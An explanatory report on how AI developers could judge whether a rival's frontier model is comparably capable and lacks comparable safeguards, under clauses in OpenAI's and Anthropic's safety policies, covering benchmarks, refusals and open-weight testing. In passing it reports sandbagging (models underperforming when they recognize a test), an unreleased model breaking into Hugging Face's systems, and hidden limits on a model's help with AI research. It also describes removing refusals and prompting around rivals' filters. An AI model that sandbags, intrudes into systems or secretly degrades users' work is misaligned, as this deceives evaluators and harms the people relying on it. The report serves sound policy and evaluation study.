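# How an AI developer can judge whether a competitor's system is comparable and lacks comparable safeguards

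## The clauses and the facts they depend on

A frontier safety policy sets out how a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") AI models will keep them from causing catastrophic harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policies have since served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

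OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitor-conditional clauses, which change their own obligations depending on what other developers do. A clause's trigger is the set of facts about a competitor that must be true for it to apply. When the trigger is met, a relaxing clause lets a developer lower its safeguards, while a restraining clause requires it to hold back or do more. To apply either kind, a company needs information about another company's models and safeguards that the other company mostly keeps private.

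### Thresholds and safeguards

A frontier safety policy consists mainly of if-then rules. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. The level of ability that triggers a rule is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human involvement. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards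 before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

A developer's safeguards can include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users type, checking who its customers are, and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filter. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

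On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the top threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation of internal systems and encryption of the model's saved copies among the protections added for the released model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Why duties might depend on rivals

In the early policies, a developer's duties depended almost entirely on its own models. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

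A footnote that Anthropic introduced in October 2024 and kept in 2025 made an exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic moved this reasoning from the footnote to the center of the policy. The introduction to the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, describes a collective action problem, in which the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer stops to build protections while others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore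 separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declined to commit to doing the latter on its own. It added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

This argument relies on the concepts of baseline risk and marginal risk. Baseline risk is the risk of severe harm from other developers' systems, whatever this developer does. Marginal risk is the risk this developer's system adds. If *B* is the probability of a catastrophe from other developers' systems, and *T* is the probability once this developer's system is also in use, the marginal risk is *T* − *B*.

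A high baseline risk does not, in general, make the marginal risk small. Suppose the baseline is 10 percent and a system would carry a 5 percent risk if it were the only one in the world. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 percent, so the marginal risk is 4.5 percent, only slightly less than 5. It falls toward zero only when the systems are substitutes, so that a terrorist turned away by this model would use the rival's and do the same damage. That is plausible for two public chatbots with the same knowledge of pathogens. It is much less plausible for a model that acts against its own developer's wishes, since misbehavior by one company's model does not prevent misbehavior by another's.

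Letting every developer reason this way is also dangerous, because each one's lowered safeguards become part of the next one's baseline. Both companies mention a "race to the bottom" on safety in the passages discussed below and present their clauses as partly a defense against it.

### OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Marginal risk", contains the clause that could let OpenAI relax its safeguards. The clause covers a scenario in which another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three areas, without "comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". That could raise the baseline risk and limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred, it could adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that area, subject to three conditions.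 It must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's while sharing information to validate that claim.

The clause is narrower than early coverage suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under section 4.3, the rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must be able to establish both facts. The clause then permits OpenAI to reduce safeguards in one area, but not to remove them altogether. For example, a rival's weak safeguards against cyberattacks would not allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards on biology.

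OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, so its adjusted safeguards must fall between the rival's level and its own original commitment. If two developers adopt this rule, they cannot both be more protective than the other, so they can spiral downward only if at least one misjudges its rival. The rule helps less when a third developer has hardly any safeguards, because both could then lower theirs to just above that developer's level without misjudging any facts. Only the condition on overall risk would constrain them.

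OpenAI also considers rivals under section 4.2, where its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards for a planned deployment are sufficient. One factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which the group assesses by reviewing other companies' deployed models that have crossed a threshold and "any public evidence" of the safeguards those companies apply. Unlike section 4.3, section 4.2 does not require OpenAI to confirm its findings rigorously, acknowledge them publicly or promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

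OpenAI does not explain how the two sections fit together. Perhaps section 4.2 covers how reviewers apply the standard, and section 4.3 covers changes to the standard itself. In practice, the two may be hard to separate. A reviewer who finds modest safeguards sufficient because rivals have already made the world riskier has done much of what section 4.3 is supposed to regulate, on weaker evidence and without telling anyone.

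The April 2025 wording still seems to be in force, though probably not for long. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet new laws, and OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the aim of bringing monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but it contains no new framework text and nothing about rivals. When OpenAI declared Astra a Critical model on September 1, its link for the Preparedness Framework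 still led to the announcement of version 2. In that version OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra appears to have reached that level before the update.

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's restraining clauses are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was already in version 3.0 in February. The appendix pairs three scenarios with three commitments, two of which concern models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of research.

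In one scenario, Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the whole industry. With nobody close behind, Anthropic loses little by delaying and the collective action problem disappears. The duty lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, even if it lacks clear evidence that the lead is gone.

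In another scenario, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as best it can assess, and must again delay if it falls short. In the remaining scenario, "general upleveling", there is strong evidence that one competitor has put in place a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay anything.

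Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to rely on its best judgment. It hopes that rivals who care about safety will "invest in legible demonstrations" that they do. In April 2026 it clarified that it may also pause when none of the scenarios applies. In the current text it promises that it would "strongly consider" doing so to improve its models' safety, which leaves the decision with the company.

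The appendix does not cover the main concern in the policy's introduction, which is that a rival with poor safeguards has, or is close to having, a highly capable model. Neither commitment to delay applies in that case, because Anthropic is not safely in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong measures.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose and whether their benefits justify them. Section 3.3 of its policy requires the report to cover more when Anthropic has determined that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and is justifying its decision to go ahead partly by marginal risk. Anthropic must then set out what it knows about how its current and future models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its judgment,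 what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that shares in Anthropic's governance.

This passage looks like a new form of the old footnote. It keeps the acknowledgment of overall risk and the duty to press for regulation. Anthropic no longer writes of lowering its requirements, but it has little need to, because it no longer binds itself to the industry-wide standard. The passage works much like a relaxing clause, but its burden of proof is lighter than OpenAI's, since Anthropic must disclose "what we know" while OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts about its rival.

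### The questions inside the trigger

The triggers involve five questions of fact: which developers count, whether the rival's model crosses the threshold, whether the rival has released the model or only developed it, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether baseline risk has risen. The clauses depend on the answers in different ways.

| Clause | Developers | Capability | Stage | Safeguards | Baseline risk | Evidence required |
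|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 (relaxing) | Any one frontier developer | High or Critical in one area | Developed or released | Not comparable to OpenAI's commitments; weaker than its adjusted level | Adjustment must not meaningfully raise overall risk | "Rigorously confirm" the scenario; share information showing that OpenAI is more protective |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 (routine review) | All others with models past a threshold | High or Critical | Deployed | Whatever the others apply | One factor among several | A review of deployments; "any public evidence" of safeguards |
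| Anthropic, in the lead (restraining) | Every competitor | Automated AI research | No rival will soon develop such a model | No bearing | No bearing | "Clear evidence" |
| Anthropic, competitors have strong measures (restraining) | Every competitor at or near the threshold | Automated AI research | Developed, or soon to be | Strong arguments that risk is contained | No bearing | "Strong evidence"; "best efforts" when matching rivals |
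| Anthropic, general upleveling (restraining) | Any one competitor | No bearing | Protection already in place | Significantly better than Anthropic's, at comparable or lower cost | No bearing | "Strong evidence" |
| Anthropic, section 3.3 (marginal risk) | "Relevant competitors" | Current and future models | Either | Compared with Anthropic's | High across the industry | "What we know" |

Neither company lists the developers it has in mind or defines "frontier developer" or "competitor", so it is unclear whether a state laboratory that sells nothing would count as a competitor. The number of developers each clause depends on matters even more. A single well-documented case would be enough for OpenAI's section 4.3. Anthropic's two commitments to delay depend on claims about every competitor, and supporting those claims requires a complete list of competitors, including those that publish least.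 OpenAI's trigger for relaxing is therefore easier to establish than Anthropic's triggers for restraint, even if the companies demanded equally good evidence for each.

Both companies judge capability by standards they wrote themselves. For AI research, OpenAI defines High as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' position in 2024. Nobody can observe that effect for a model that OpenAI's researchers do not have. A developer can meet the threshold for Critical by achieving a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A rival's own staff are best placed to see whether the rival has done this.

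Anthropic has a similar difficulty. It defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. For example, if a year's progress had been worth a 9-fold increase in effective scale, it would have to become roughly 81-fold. The doubling must also be plausibly due to automation rather than extra staff or computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, so that constant or slowing overall progress does not cross it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. When discussing its own models, for which it has all the data, Anthropic said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Such revisions also change the trigger in Appendix A, which uses the same definition.

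The available evidence depends on whether a model has been released or only developed. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale but not one that a rival keeps in-house, and they can only forecast a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic needs such a forecast to judge whether any competitor will "soon" have one, though it does not say how many months "soon" means. OpenAI's framework is slightly inconsistent about whether the model must be released. Section 4.3 covers a system that a rival might "develop or release", while the change log describes the clause as applying when another actor "releases" one. The section itself presumably governs, so a secret model could meet the trigger if OpenAI could find out enough about it.

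Baseline risk is the least clearly defined term. OpenAI writes that a rival's conduct "could" increase it significantly, so OpenAI does not strictly have to confirm an increase as part of the scenario. The increase still matters because lower safeguards must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and they can meet that condition only if the rival's system already offers attackers much the same help. Anthropic must determine that industry-wide risk is "high". Neither company gives a figure, a method or a list of things to measure.

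Section 4.3 also depends on whether the rival's safeguards are "comparable", a word OpenAI does not define. In Appendix A, Anthropic uses the word only about effort and cost. It otherwise writes of "analogous" mitigations and an "overall risk reduction posture", which it does not define either. Two companies' safeguards could be called comparable because they use the same measures, because an attacker would need about the same skill and money to get past them, or because the same residual risk remains. Safeguards can be comparable in one of these senses but not in another. OpenAI's own framework allows quite different kinds of safeguard: a model may be robust against attempts to extract dangerous help, monitors may catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy customers may get access. If OpenAI relied mainly on refusals and a rival relied on checking every customer's identity, nothing in the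 text would settle whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

Section 4.3 also leaves unclear which measures belong in the comparison. It mentions only "safeguards", which OpenAI often treats as separate from "security controls". But if security controls were excluded, there would be nothing to compare at the High threshold for AI research, where OpenAI's table of thresholds requires only security controls. So the comparison probably has to include how well the rival protects its model weights, which few companies will describe in detail to a competitor.

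Even a reviewer at OpenAI who knew everything about a rival's defenses would have to decide what to measure them against, because OpenAI's own standard is also vague. The rival's safeguards must fall short of those OpenAI has "committed to", but OpenAI has committed to safeguards that are sufficient, and it calls its list of examples illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse and calls the High standard "super vague". Version 2 has no standard for Critical models, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified one. The protections OpenAI later described for Astra give some idea of what it now thinks necessary, but that description covers only one model and is not part of the framework.

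## Estimating the dangerous capabilities of a rival's model

Calling a rival's model comparable to a developer's own can mean that the two are about equally capable or that both are past the same capability threshold. Suppose a score of 50 on some biology test marked OpenAI's High threshold. A rival's model that scored 55 and an OpenAI model that scored 80 would both be past the threshold, though far from equally capable. Two models that each scored 45 would be equally capable, but neither would be past the threshold.

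The trigger in OpenAI's section 4.3 uses the threshold sense of "comparable", since it requires the rival's system to have High or Critical capability. Whether the two models are equally capable still matters, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise. An attacker would get better help from the model that scores 80 than from the rival's, so lowering the stronger model's safeguards would add risk even if the trigger were met. Anthropic's two commitments to delay also depend on a threshold, but Anthropic must compare the actual models when its Risk Reports rely on marginal risk.

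Outsiders can more easily judge whether two models are equally capable, by giving both the same test, than whether a model is above a capability threshold. The second judgment requires connecting a test score with a real-world effect, such as how much closer the model brings a novice to a working weapon. For its own models, OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are test scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the results alongside other evidence. OpenAI runs these tests at the model's highest settings, with its best supporting software, on a version that almost never refuses. It could apply the same cut-off scores to a rival's model, but it could rarely reproduce those test conditions.

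### Public benchmarks and combined indices

The easiest evidence to get is a model's published scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic grading. Reading these scores doesn't violate any terms of service. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes benchmarks as the only kind of test that outsiders can easily compare across companies. Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's published biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The companies described the rest in too little detail for readers to interpret the results.

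Two models have often taken different benchmarks, so several organizations combine the scores into an index. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes one way to do this, which is to choose a set of tests for a field and give each a weight. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates from the data how much each benchmark reveals. Epoch draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

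expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability rises. A model should score 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from 41 benchmarks. It can do this because many models have taken several of the same tests, and each overlap helps to show which tests are harder. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a range of plausible values for every other model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent.

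That last rule exists because very high and very low scores give little information about capability. The abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Under the formula, a rise from 50 to 53 percent on it corresponds to about 0.6 index points, while a rise from 95 to 98 percent corresponds to about 4.5. A few badly written questions can therefore distort the estimate for a strong model far more than for a middling one. Tests of hacking ability have become too easy especially quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described several groups, including the testing lab Irregular, that were building replacements in the summer of 2026.

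Benchmarks that are too easy can hide a difference between two models. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some observers argued was just as good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons for the confusion. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks they shared, and some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. When Epoch added newer, harder tests, the released version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

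### From general ability to dangerous ability

Many models have good general scores but few public results on dangerous tasks, so it would help if general scores predicted performance on those tasks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. It is 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 across categories. Some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, which almost any test will rank correctly. A company judging a rival usually has to compare models released within months of each other, and the correlation among those is probably weaker. Epoch's categories also do not include biology or cybersecurity.

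For biology, there is some direct evidence that general scores predict dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared two of the company's models, gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had similar general scores. After both were trained not to refuse, their biology scores were also similar, although gpt-oss's initial training included only about half as much biology-related text. This is a single pair of models from one company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, measures biology capabilities separately. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies and includes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses Epoch's method.

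The general index is a poor guide to hacking ability because it contains almost no hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI, for which Epoch added 34 cyber benchmarks. A model that scores higher on the cyber index than on the general one is unusually good at hacking for its overall ability. But Epoch scales the two indexes to rise at the same pace, so comparing them can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability. A cyber index may also combine skills that should be measured separately. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at turning known flaws into working attacks, but was much less sure that it was better at finding new flaws. When the model examined curl, a heavily audited software library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity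 involves both finding flaws and exploiting them.

A developer can use general scores to pick out which rivals' models deserve a closer look, but OpenAI would need much stronger evidence to "rigorously confirm" that a model is past a threshold.

### Tests through a rival's paid service

A developer can also buy access to a rival's model and run its own dangerous-capability tests. This lets the developer control the questions, settings and grading, and use unpublished questions that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

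The terms of service seem to allow ordinary testing, though not everything a thorough tester would want to do. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers from using output to develop competing models and from trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". One version of Anthropic's commercial terms (Anthropic, 2024) bars customers from using the service to build a competing product or train competing models, and from reverse engineering it. Neither passage mentions benchmarking, but a company that tests a rival's model to decide how many safeguards its own product needs is arguably doing something close to product development.

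In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken these terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reports OpenAI's reply that evaluating other companies' systems is standard practice in the industry. Anthropic agreed, and said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A developer's ability to test a rival's model therefore depends partly on the rival's permission.

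Testing a rival's model through a paid service also reveals the test questions to the rival. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A competitor with a secret set of questions about pathogens would have at least as much reason not to run them.

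### What refusals leave unmeasured

The bigger obstacle is that a well-protected model refuses to answer the questions that matter most. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which had more restricted access. Filters checked each prompt and could block it or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that the model refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

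When a model refuses some dangerous questions, testers can still calculate a range for its true score, meaning the score it would get if it refused none. Suppose it refuses 40 percent of the questions and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 0.60 × 0.80, or 48 percent. This is its true score if it could have answered none of the refused questions correctly. If it could have answered all of them, its true score is 48 + 40, or 88 percent. In general, if a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, its true score lies between (1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*, so the width of the range equals the refusal rate.

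Whether the range is too wide to be useful depends on the cut-off. The model would pass a cut-off of 45 percent even if every refusal counted as a failure, and it would clearly miss a cut-off of 90 percent, at least on this test. The tester cannot tell whether the model passes if the cut-off is between 48 and 88 percent. If the test had the same slope as ARC-AGI, the range would span about 10 points on the Epoch scale, half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

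Leaving out the refused questions and reporting 80 percent is right only if the model would have done equally well on them, and refusals are not random. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, closely matches the example, though it does not test dangerous knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1, a later version, refused 40.93 percent of the benchmark's items, including 71 percent of those about code but only 3 percent of those about games. The score on the answered questions would mostly reflect the subjects the filter rarely blocks.

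Vals AI's results for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how much the treatment of refusals can change a score. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The gap implies that Fable 5 refused at least 37.6 percent of the questions. Because the higher score includes Opus 4.8's answers, Fable 5's own ability could have been anywhere from 55.56 percent to 93.18 percent or higher.

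Refusal rates differ so much between companies that they can hide real differences in ability. *RefusalBench* tested 19 leading models on the same biology prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came from the service around the model rather than its weights. If so, the knowledge is still in the model, and someone who got past the filter could use it.

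A tester can count refusals but may not notice limits that the developer hides. With Fable 5, Anthropic at first also limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's apology and its promise to make these limits visible. While they were hidden, a competitor measuring the model's ability at AI research could have recorded a low score without any sign that something was wrong. The formula above would not have helped, because *r* was unknown.

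A tester has two obvious ways around refusals. It can try to trick the model into answering, which OpenAI's terms forbid, or it can ask harmless questions that require the same skills. OpenAI mostly does the latter in its own biology tests, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and Wallace and colleagues saw many refusals on only one of their internal biology tests. But harmless questions did not work on Fable 5, whose filters blocked nearly all of biology.

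Outsiders can measure a model's dangerous abilities most easily when its safeguards are weak or absent. This suits section 4.3 fairly well, since OpenAI needs to examine rivals that lack comparable safeguards. But if a rival's filters stop customers who follow the rules and not attackers who break them, OpenAI might be unable to confirm an ability that criminals were already using. Anthropic has committed to delay if it has clear evidence that it is in the lead. A wide range of possible scores for a rival is not clear evidence, so the commitment would not apply.

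### Full testing of downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computers, without the filters on the developer's service. A tester can then remove a model's refusals, train it further and give it better tools. The license still governs what the tester may do, but some licenses permit modification, including Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

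OpenAI's work before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 is the clearest public example of a developer considering rivals' dangerous capabilities when deciding whether to release a model. There seems to be no similar public case from 2026. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, up to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. These questions reflect two meanings of "comparable": the first measures the model against a threshold, and the second measures it against other models.

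To answer these questions, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the part of a skilled attacker with a large computing budget. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology, and another to do well at hacking. They compared the biology version with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold. In cybersecurity they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so those results don't show how it compares with rivals' models.

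The specially trained model beat o3 by one point on one of the internal biology tests and did worse on the others. Its lead over the three open models was mostly small. It matched Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, narrowly beat DeepSeek's model at finding errors in published procedures, and was within the margin of error of all three on long questions about biological threats. It was clearly ahead only on a new set of questions about fixing failed experiments. In separate tests by SecureBio, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on average. It scored below o3 at hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

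The long questions about biological threats also show how much capability refusals can hide. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every one. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. An outsider who tested only the released version and counted refusals as failures would have concluded that the model had no capability in this area.

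OpenAI used prompts designed to get around the refusals of its rivals' models, but it did not retrain them, as it had gpt-oss, or give them the same web-browsing tools, so it probably underestimated what they could do. Wallace and colleagues point out that this made their conclusion safer, because a rival's model that did as well as gpt-oss despite the handicap was at least as capable. Where gpt-oss did better, however, the extra training might be the whole reason. A company that wanted to show it was ahead of its rivals would have to put the same effort into their models as into its own.

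According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after the extra training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI did not need section 4.3, since the model was below the threshold at which that clause applies.

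The answer to the second question changed while OpenAI was working on it. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI relied on them in concluding that gpt-oss added little. The same model would have looked like more of an advance a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues also warn that open models could pass the High threshold through a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, without any single one looking like a big step.

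OpenAI had some outside review of its method. SecureBio, the testing organization METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

Running tests on the model's weights is the best way to measure a rival's dangerous capabilities, but it works only for developers that publish their weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and the models that worry OpenAI and Anthropic most are usually closed.

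### Weak tests and models out of reach

Even a test with no refusals may understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats the results of its own tests as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. In the example above, 88 percent is the upper limit only for that way of asking the questions, because better elicitation could also raise the score on the questions the model answered.

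The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a challenge on each independent try will succeed at least once in 12 tries 93 percent of the time. A tester who allowed one try would report 20 percent for the same model. Scores also depend on how much text a model may read and write during a task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an estimate from the AI Security Institute that assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. For the institute's simulated network attacks, Epoch AI relied almost entirely on runs with a limit of 100 million. A company that tests its own model more thoroughly than a rival's is likely to overrate its own by comparison.

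A model might also perform worse because it recognizes a test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and its policy lets testers either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. A customer who cannot retrain the rival's model has fewer methods to try and will more often have to use the upper bound. An upper bound is sensible when a company is deciding how to protect its own model. But a generous upper bound on a rival's model would make the trigger for relaxing safeguards look closer to being met, so OpenAI would need a lower bound there instead.

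None of these methods works on a model that outsiders can't use. Independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. OpenAI did give SecureBio access to an unreleased model that showed no refusals, and the model outscored every human expert who had taken the same virology test. A competitor would not ordinarily get such access.

The remaining method is forecasting, but recent forecasts have not been precise enough to show what a competitor will "soon" have. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take human experts, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview then arrived about seven months ahead of Epoch's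 trend.

An index can at least reveal a sudden acceleration after the fact. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, suggests using the method to detect the kind of rapid gains that might follow if AI automated AI research. Google DeepMind, a competitor in this field, funded the paper, though Epoch controls the index. But a jump in a rival's scores would not show whether the cause was automated research or something else, such as more computers, and that difference matters for Anthropic's threshold.

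## Comparing a rival's safeguards with one's own

Once OpenAI has confirmed that a rival's model has High capability, it must still judge whether the rival lacks "comparable safeguards". That phrase could mean the same measures, the same strength or the same residual risk, and a rival's safeguards may be comparable in one of these senses but not in another.

### Three readings of "comparable"

Two developers can both truthfully report that they use refusals and filters, yet have very different protection. Comparing lists of measures is the easiest check, but it doesn't show how well those measures work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to defeat others. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort each company put into its defenses.

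A list of safeguards can also count against a developer that achieves the same protection in another way. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require different safeguards for different kinds of access. A model open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Anthropic instead required access controls and monitoring for use by its own staff and sufficiently trusted customers.

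Comparing the strength of safeguards means comparing how much skill, time or money an attacker would need to get past them. Outsiders can test this for at least some safeguards, but the comparison leaves out who can access the model and how much harm they could do with it.

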